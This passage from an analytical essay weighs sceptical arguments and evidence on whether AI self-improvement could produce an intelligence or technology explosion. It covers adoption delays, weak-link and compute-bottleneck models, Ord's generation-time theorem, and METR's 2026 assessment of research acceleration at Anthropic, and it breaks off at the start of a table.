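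Some of the sceptics' arguments deny that an explosion can happen at all. Others only give reasons for it to take longer.

### Adoption takes longer than invention

The best-known case against a proliferative explosion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. The paper separates invention, in which researchers find new methods, from application, in which companies turn the methods into products, and from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption can go only as fast as organisations can change, however quickly AI laboratories invent new methods.

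Factories show how slow adoption can be. Electric power was on sale in the 1880s, but factory owners at first just replaced their central steam engines with central electric motors and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and retrained their staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

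They also argue that developers often need to use AI in the real world to make it reliable. For example, a self-driving car has to encounter rare situations on real roads, and safety limits how quickly a company can add cars. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a strong form of this objection, in which AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job and collecting them takes years or decades. The paper reports a determined search for a data shortage that would stop progress from accelerating, and concludes that such shortages would only slow the acceleration.

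The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that much of the change doesn't have to wait for slow organisations. An AI company can put copies of a new model to work on research as soon as it finishes training the model. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that don't. AI may also need less preparation than electric motors did, because a capable enough system can use the same software and documents as a human employee.

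Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect a delay in ordinary workplaces, perhaps a long one in hospitals and courts, but much less reason to doubt an intelligence explosion inside one company. They accept part of this. In late 2025, they published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do practically everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it in the near future, but they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

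### Acemoglu's forecast of small gains

Even wide adoption might not raise output much. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He used a standard result for small changes: the gain to the whole economy is the share of activity that a technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving there. His calculation has four steps:

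1. Language models and related tools could help with tasks that make up about 20% of the economy.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI would save about 27% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour is slightly more than half of all costs, so the total saving would be about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

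Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.53%, because the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones.

His assumptions about AI's abilities are out of date. The 20% came from a 2023 judgement of which tasks language models could then speed up. The 27% came from experiments in which people wrote short documents or answered customers' questions with the help of an early chatbot. By 2026, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI was saying its systems could handle well-defined research tasks under human direction, including assignments lasting several days.

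Updating the numbers makes a large difference but doesn't produce an explosion. If AI could help with 60% of tasks, companies found it profitable for 60% of those, and it cut the labour cost of those tasks by 60%, the same formula would give a gain of almost 12% over a decade, or about 1.1% a year. Even if AI did all work for nothing, the formula would give only about 54%, because it counts only a one-time saving on the tasks people do today and leaves out AI workers whose earnings pay for more AI workers.

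Acemoglu also left major scientific discoveries by AI out of his forecast, since he thought they were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. That judgment was easier to defend before an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, in 88 hours. A proof doesn't raise output by itself, so he could still be right about the economic effect. But his forecast is evidence only against large gains in the decade after 2024 from AI like that of 2023, so it is of little use in judging whether a technology explosion will happen.

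### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose equation underlies many models of an explosion, has also helped develop one of the main arguments against a rapid one. The argument is that output is limited by the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

Suppose a workshop employs 100 people to make chairs. Half of them cut the parts and half assemble them, and each group can handle 50 chairs a day. Then a machine takes over the cutting for free. At first, output doesn't rise, because the 50 assemblers can still assemble only 50 chairs a day. If all the cutters retrain as assemblers, output doubles to 100 chairs a day, but it can't go any higher, however many parts the machine cuts.

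More generally, if a share s of the work is automated and everyone moves to the rest, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half the work can at most double output, and automating 90% can at most raise it tenfold.

The workshop is an extreme case because extra parts can't make up for a lack of assembly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a more flexible formula. A simple version, with half the tasks automated, is:

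Y = (½ a^ρ + ½ b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, a is the amount of automated work and b is the amount of human work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The table shows how much output rises if automated work multiplies while human work stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the automated work | 1,000 times | A million times | Upper limit |
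|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | none |
| 0.9 | 2.9-fold | 17-fold | 88-fold | 512-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | no rise | no rise | no rise | no rise |

The first two rows differ little after a tenfold rise but greatly after a millionfold one. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell them apart using data from past automation, even though they have very different implications for a technology explosion. Forethought's formula for combining thought with laboratory work uses an elasticity of 1, the most optimistic value in the table.

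In 2026, Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a weak-link model to the history of American automation. In the model, automation speeds up growth gradually. By 2040, output is only about 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 about 19% higher.

The best reply is that AI may automate the weak links too. Suppose AI has automated half the work, and each year it automates half of what remains. The limit on output is twice the original level at first, then four times, then eight times, so output can double every year even though people remain a bottleneck. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes the same point with a fuller model. In the version without weak links, automating only 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The article treats weak links as important but shows that AI can offset their drag if it automates new tasks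 fast enough.

The weak-link argument rules out a technology explosion only if AI remains unable to do some essential work. Otherwise, it implies only a delay until AI can do nearly everything, after which growth could rise steeply. Jones and Tonetti's slow path depends on future automation resembling past automation, an assumption that people who expect an explosion reject.

Scientific tests may be one of the hardest links to improve. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who choose which idea to test next. A researcher picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of all the ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is:

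β + (1 − β)p

Greater intelligence raises β but doesn't make tests faster. If one idea in ten would work, a researcher with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 91% of tests and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 19%, so the first makes progress 4.8 times as fast. This advantage approaches nine times as good ideas become rarer, but never exceeds it. Slow tests hold back even a perfect researcher, who in the simulation needed 9.4 units of time in a digital field but 902 in a physical field where each test took 100 times as long.

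The ninefold limit depends on how good ordinary researchers already are. If human scientists had a β of 0.009, the limit would be hundredfold. Luuk's researchers also test one idea at a time, whereas a large AI workforce could run many tests at once or invent quicker ones. Still, the simulation gives good reason to expect chemistry and medicine to speed up later than mathematics and software.

### Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement

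Slow hospitals and long drug trials don't stop AI from improving AI. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether that process would lead to an intelligence explosion. He argues that an explosion would require growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people, and that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs correspondingly strong evidence.

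Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Ideas get harder to find, chips face physical limits, and one slow input can hold up all the others. He also cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, where exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in performance. If intelligence behaves like this, doubling the resources put into AI would fall far short of doubling its intelligence.

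Thorstad then examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion and finds too little support for their key assumptions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, treats the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. If an AI supplies that effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Thorstad asks why recalcitrance would stay constant when it rises in most fields of research.

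One objection to the evidence from chess and weather forecasting is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, such as Elo ratings. The argument that ideas get harder to find supports gradual progress only if the difficulty rises fast enough to outweigh the extra research effort, and Forethought concluded that in software it probably hadn't. The evidence on bottlenecks is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting results from two ways of modelling the need for computing power.

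Thorstad shows that nobody has established that growth would accelerate for a long time. But progress wouldn't need to accelerate for long to change the world. Even if the acceleration fizzled out, software could become many times more efficient within a few years. Ord agrees that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, but he does not rule out faster-than-exponential growth.

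*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* also makes a simpler argument, that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit. Smartphone sales grew explosively until most buyers had a phone, and an invasive species spreads until it fills its territory. The same reply applies here, because in both examples an explosion happened before the limit ended it.

### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for his early optimism about solar power, argues from more recent data. He expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

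A loop needs a strength of at least 1 to sustain itself, and this estimate implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. In a simple loop, a 10% improvement in AI would then lead to a further improvement of 1% to 2%, followed by much smaller ones. The total improvement would be 11% to 12.5%, and further progress would depend on people, money and chips from outside the loop.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on its own staff. According to these reports, the tokens OpenAI used per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Token use doubled almost seven times, so each doubling went with about 7% more experiments.

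Naam also notes that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had led people to expect. The Rundown AI reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so its figures may not represent all of the agents' work.

The comparison between tokens and experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. Experiments need computing power, so if a company has few spare chips, even very capable AI researchers can't run many more experiments. AI could also make each experiment more useful without increasing their number. Token use may also vary widely between researchers, which the average doesn't show. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, while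 researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. If the heaviest users run agents on work of little value, the number of tokens will rise much faster than the amount of research.

Naam argues more broadly that each step of AI progress is harder than the last. Training a model and giving it longer to think both have steeply diminishing returns, so developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. He cites Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* the current pace of progress. If he is right, AI could do a growing share of the research without visibly speeding up progress, because its extra work would only offset the growing difficulty.

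Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had become more expensive. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

One reply to Naam is that he measures the feedback loop while people still do some of the most difficult work. A weak-link model predicts a weak loop at this stage, because AI that does half the research can at most double the pace of research, and the feedback becomes strong only when little human work remains. So a weak loop in 2026 fits both gradual progress and a later explosion. Naam answers that returns would still diminish even if autonomous AI did all the research and coding. That is true, but how steeply they would diminish is uncertain, and researchers face the same question when they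 estimate r.

Naam's estimate appears to rest on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Two of that paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the model's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain part is how much an increase in AI's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and Naam's conclusion depends heavily on this. The two authors consider several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

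Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's report on Anthropic found one less than six weeks later (discussed in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). He had acknowledged that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his estimate. His essay is a reasonable argument against an imminent runaway explosion, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

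A further objection is that AI research may suit AI unusually well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. In both fields, he argues, AI can check its answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from many areas. The comparison works better for small programming improvements than for ideas that can only be tested in a very large training run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

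### Whether more copies would be enough

Developers could try to make up for a weak loop by running far more copies. In October 2026, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this would mainly add speed. In experiments, AI agents working in parallel can get through many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

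Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI will become central to building AI, but that adding agents and computing power will also bring more repetition and waste. He therefore expects that, in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

The Navier–Stokes solution is important evidence on the other side, because many people credit it to a large group of agents working together. But one success isn't enough to separate the effect of many agents from the effect of a better model. Naam himself says that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change.

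His argument is about copies that do research, so it weakens the case for an intelligence explosion much more than the case for a proliferative one.

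## What could slow self-improvement: computing power, time and limits

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, the work would still take time and computing power (compute), and there is presumably some limit to how good software can get. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers five inputs that could run short: human labour, data, compute to run AI researchers, compute to test their ideas, and compute to train new models. These shortages matter most for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because it would have to happen without extra chips.

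### How far thought can replace experiments

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it and checking whether the model does better. If an AI workforce grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for such tests. The researchers would have to make up for the missing experiments with more thought.

The weak-link formula from the economics of automation works here too, with compute for experiments (K) and research labour (L) as the two inputs:

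F = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute and L is labour. The elasticity σ now measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If today's compute and labour each count as 1, effort is also 1. With unlimited labour and the same compute, the second term vanishes and effort rises to 2, so adding AI researchers, however many or capable, could at most double the pace of research.

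The limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1:

| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.7-fold | 5.0-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.83 | 6-fold | 24-fold | about 30-fold |
| 0.91 | 8-fold | about 110-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | no limit |

Economists put σ at about 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws on economic studies with estimates from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at between twofold and a hundredfold.

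A cap on research effort also affects whether progress can keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions for a company whose chips are fixed and whose AI can do everything its researchers do. In the notation of Jones's equation, they are:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever the returns parameter r is above 1, just as it would if experiments needed no compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share of research effort is above 1.
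- If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find. Human researchers alone would then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even the middle case requires a high r. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by two Epoch AI researchers, estimates from company spending that compute makes up about two-thirds of the research input. That leaves one-third for labour, so r would have to be above 3.

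The essay applies this to OpenAI after late 2022. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models about threefold. With a two-thirds weight on compute, the combined inputs grew slightly faster than training efficiency, which gives an r just under 1. A third of that is only about 0.3. But the two-thirds weight assumes a competitive market, in which each input's share of spending matches its contribution, and the AI chip market is not very competitive.

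### Two answers from the same company data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. This gives an equation that they could fit to data:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

H is the number of staff, w is their average wage and p is the price of compute. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They give a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

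Whitfill and Wu then supposed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This version depends on how many such experiments the company can run, and its estimate of the elasticity σ is −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

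The same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, compute falls to a tenth of its old price, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in compute, σ is 2, which is a very strong response to the price. But suppose the largest training runs also become 100 times bigger. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and the company still runs as many per researcher. Measured in near-frontier experiments, σ is zero, because the company didn't cut back at all when their price rose.

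The data can't show which version is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they spent on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, because calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which is on the other side of the crucial threshold.

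The Epoch AI essay suggests a more direct test: give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover.

### Smaller experiments, and gains that need scale

Forethought expects labour to replace compute in AI research more easily than it replaces equipment in a factory. Researchers with plenty of time to think can design more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and stop them as soon as the result is clear. A company that makes washing machines can't do much of this. The economic estimates of how easily labour replaces equipment also come from data in which the ratio between the two varied only about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more.

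Those estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Forethought's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of compute slows progress only a little at first, and severely only after research labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

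Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for both AI researchers and experiments, the same chips can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both K and L double in the formula, so F doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates as long as r is above 1.

This works only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of a fixed ability. If they have to use models almost as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more compute as the best models grow. Forethought points out that over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments over time, yet algorithms kept improving.

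However, the growth of training runs may itself have produced much of that improvement in algorithms. According to earlier research, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small models with older and newer components and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. At a low level of performance, all the changes they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

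At a higher level of performance, which took more compute, the gap widened to 29-fold. The main cause was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer. If the trend continues up to 2023 compute levels, this switch alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

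A company with a fixed stock of chips might invent something as good as the transformer, but it couldn't train larger models each year to gain more from it. It might not even realize what it had invented. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm.

The evidence for this dependence on scale requires a huge extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of leading models in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may explain much of the progress in software, and a shortage of compute might slow that kind of progress less. The paper also estimates recent software progress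 at about tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold, compared with the usual estimate of threefold. Faster progress from the same research effort would mean a higher r.

That essay still predicts that compute will be a strong bottleneck, and gives about a 15% chance that software will become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. Forethought gives 10–40% for nearly the same event. The two disagree about how strong the bottleneck is, but neither concludes that it rules out an explosion or that one this large is likely.

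### More AI researchers or more capable ones

A fixed supply of chips limits how many AI researchers can run, as well as how many experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published in October 2026, examines this limit on its own. In his model, AI can do some research tasks, and people must do the rest. Better software can let AI do more of the tasks (capability) or let the same chips do more work on the tasks AI already does (efficiency).

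Improving only AI's efficiency or only its capability isn't enough to sustain exponential progress. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do theirs. More capable AI can take over those tasks, but without efficiency gains the same number of AI workers have to cover more work. In that case, a company with the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers and 1,000 human ones would never have more than 11,000 researchers' worth of labour, even if its AI learned to do every task, and a fixed workforce can't keep progress exponential when ideas get harder to find.

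An explosion therefore requires two returns parameters above 1. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency parameter at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, because the efficiency of running AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives a returns parameter of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

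Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Both parameters were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the efficiency parameter fell short. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The paper warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. It does not account for a possible shortage of compute for experiments or training, so an explosion would be less likely if either shortage were serious.

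### Why the length of each step matters

An AI company has to finish a better system before that system can help to build its successor. Jones's equation leaves out this delay. It treats progress as continuous, with every improvement helping the next one immediately. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. He compares it with the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps.

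If every step takes the same time, growth can be extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months and raises the level of ability, A, by A². If A starts at 2, it rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million after a year. A is still finite, and will be on any later date, because only a limited number of three-month steps fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time measured in generations, reaches infinity after half a generation, or about six weeks, before the first new model is finished.

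Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact conditions for steps of any length. If the nth turn of the loop takes a time T_n and adds ΔA_n to the AI's ability, then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

ΣT_n is finite, and ΣΔA_n = +∞

Infinitely many turns of self-improvement have to fit into a finite time, and their combined gains have to grow without limit. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other.

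| Length of successive turns | Gain in each turn | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| Always three months | A² | No |
| 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ … | A grows 2^A-fold | No |
| 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | 1 | Yes, after two years |
| 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | No, the total gain never exceeds 2 |

The second row doesn't produce singular growth because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, though slowly. Only a finite number of turns can therefore fit into any period, even though each is shorter than the last. The third row produces singular growth with tiny gains, which shows that shorter turns matter more for singular growth than bigger improvements.

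Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which has the same series of doublings as Chalmers's speed explosion, meets both conditions. Its turns take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if the speed doesn't double each time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the turns take 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the turns take 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 years and so on, and the total grows without limit.

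Both models assume that a generation can become arbitrarily short, which Ord considers highly unlikely. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions, but that program is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. A better training method takes months to produce benefits, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI could shorten these times, but probably not to zero.

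Growth can also accelerate without being singular. Ord imagines some measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the usual economic models, which are variants of dA/dt = kA^r (where r is Ord's exponent, not the returns parameter), any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. But if Ord's pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year and never become infinite. With continuous compounding, it would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date.

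Ord's theorem is therefore a reason to doubt a literal singularity, but it doesn't imply that progress will be slow. He notes that AI research running at a constant ten times its old speed would be dangerous enough, since it would make a decade of progress every year.

### From acceleration to a plateau

If generation times have a minimum, Ord thinks that an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through four phases:

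1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at roughly its old pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each turn of the loop, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time approaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but far faster than before.
4. AI approaches some upper limit, and growth levels off.

To put numbers on the middle phases, suppose each turn doubles AI's ability, the first turn takes 13 weeks, and each later turn takes 20% less time than the one before. Without a minimum time per turn, ability would reach infinity after 65 weeks. If no turn can take less than a week, there is no singularity, but the change is still enormous. The acceleration ends after 12 turns and about 60 weeks, when ability has risen about 4,000-fold. By week 65 it has risen about 65,000-fold and is doubling every week.

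The third phase depends on each turn multiplying ability by a constant factor. If each turn instead added a constant amount, growth after week 60 would be linear.

### When a score reaches infinity

How fast AI seems to be improving depends partly on the measure. A logarithmic scale such as Elo can turn exponential growth into a straight line. It can't do the same for singular growth, in which a quantity goes to infinity in a finite time, because the quantity's logarithm also goes to infinity in that time.

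Other measures can become infinite even when nothing dramatic is happening. Suppose an AI makes ten mistakes in every thousand tasks, then five, then none. The average number of tasks per mistake goes from 100 to 200 to infinity, while the success rate goes from 99% to 99.5% to 100%. Ord uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity like this that disappears under a different measure.

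He has the same worry about METR's time horizon, which could in theory become infinite if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests. Such an AI might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute. This is a weakness in Tadepalli's capability estimate, which uses the time horizon to gauge how much research AI can take over.

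A related problem is that the growth rate of efficiency depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same improved design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. Anyone who puts such a growth rate into a model of an explosion has to decide which comparison matters to AI researchers who already use transformers.

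Generation times are easier to interpret because they are measured in standard units, such as months. Ord suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for the main stages of training.

### How much room is left for improvement

Even perfect intelligence would have limits, but Ord points out that an explosion could stop well before reaching them, when silicon chips or neural networks can't be improved any further or when useful training data runs out.

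Forethought has roughly estimated how far each of the three feedback loops could raise effective compute. It measures the increases in factors of ten, so 12 factors of ten make a trillionfold increase.

| Feedback loop | Factors of ten | How Forethought reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 5 to learn as efficiently as a human, then about 7 more |
| Chip technology | about 6 | 2 with present kinds of chips, then 4 more to reach a physical limit on energy use |
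| Chip production | about 5 | Energy that people could capture on Earth |

The software figure starts from a guess that developers will need about 10^29 operations to train the first AI as capable as top human experts. Forethought estimates that human learning takes about 10^24 operations, based on a brain performing 10^15 operations a second for 30 years. The gap is five orders of magnitude, but it would be only three if the first such AI took 10^27 operations to train. The comparison may also overstate how efficiently the brain learns, because the brain starts life with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce.

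The other seven factors of ten are far more speculative, and Forethought is very uncertain about them. Taken literally, they mean that someone could train an AI as capable as a top human expert with 10^17 operations. Hardware that performs 10^15 operations a second would do that in 100 seconds. It's hard to see what evidence could support that today. But the figure covers only training efficiency and leaves out other ways to improve software.

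The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis in Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Chips that avoid erasing information might do better, but nobody knows whether they would be practical. For chip production, capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another nine factors of ten.

AI's capabilities would grow less than these numbers imply. Forethought estimates that a trillionfold gain from software would produce about four jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, if the recent relationship between effective compute and ability continued.

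A trillionfold gain is about 40 doublings. Effective compute for training has recently doubled about every three months, and at that pace the software loop would reach its limit in roughly ten years. Forethought thinks a doubling every day might be possible in theory, because developers can make and test some improvements to a finished model within a day. At that speed, the loop would take 40 days. But those quick improvements would eventually run out, and progress would then have to wait for developers to train new models.

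There might be little warning before the limit. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

Here M is the highest level that A can reach. If M is a trillion times the starting level, then after 36 of the 40 doublings needed to reach it, A is only 7% of M and its growth rate is still 93% of its initial value. If ideas get steadily harder to find, as they do in Jones's equation, progress could slow much earlier.

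## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is probably the best public evidence on whether an intelligence explosion could be starting inside an AI company. It has little bearing on a proliferative explosion or a technology explosion, because it doesn't cover how widely AI has spread or how fast other sciences are advancing.

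### What METR saw, and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

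The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to these models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff. METR also learned when models had become available to most Anthropic employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before customers get access to it, if they ever do.

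METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other companies speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders have to take part of METR's argument on trust.

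### How solid is the doubling?

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed.

The public part of the argument uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of calculating the speed-up give different results.

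| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
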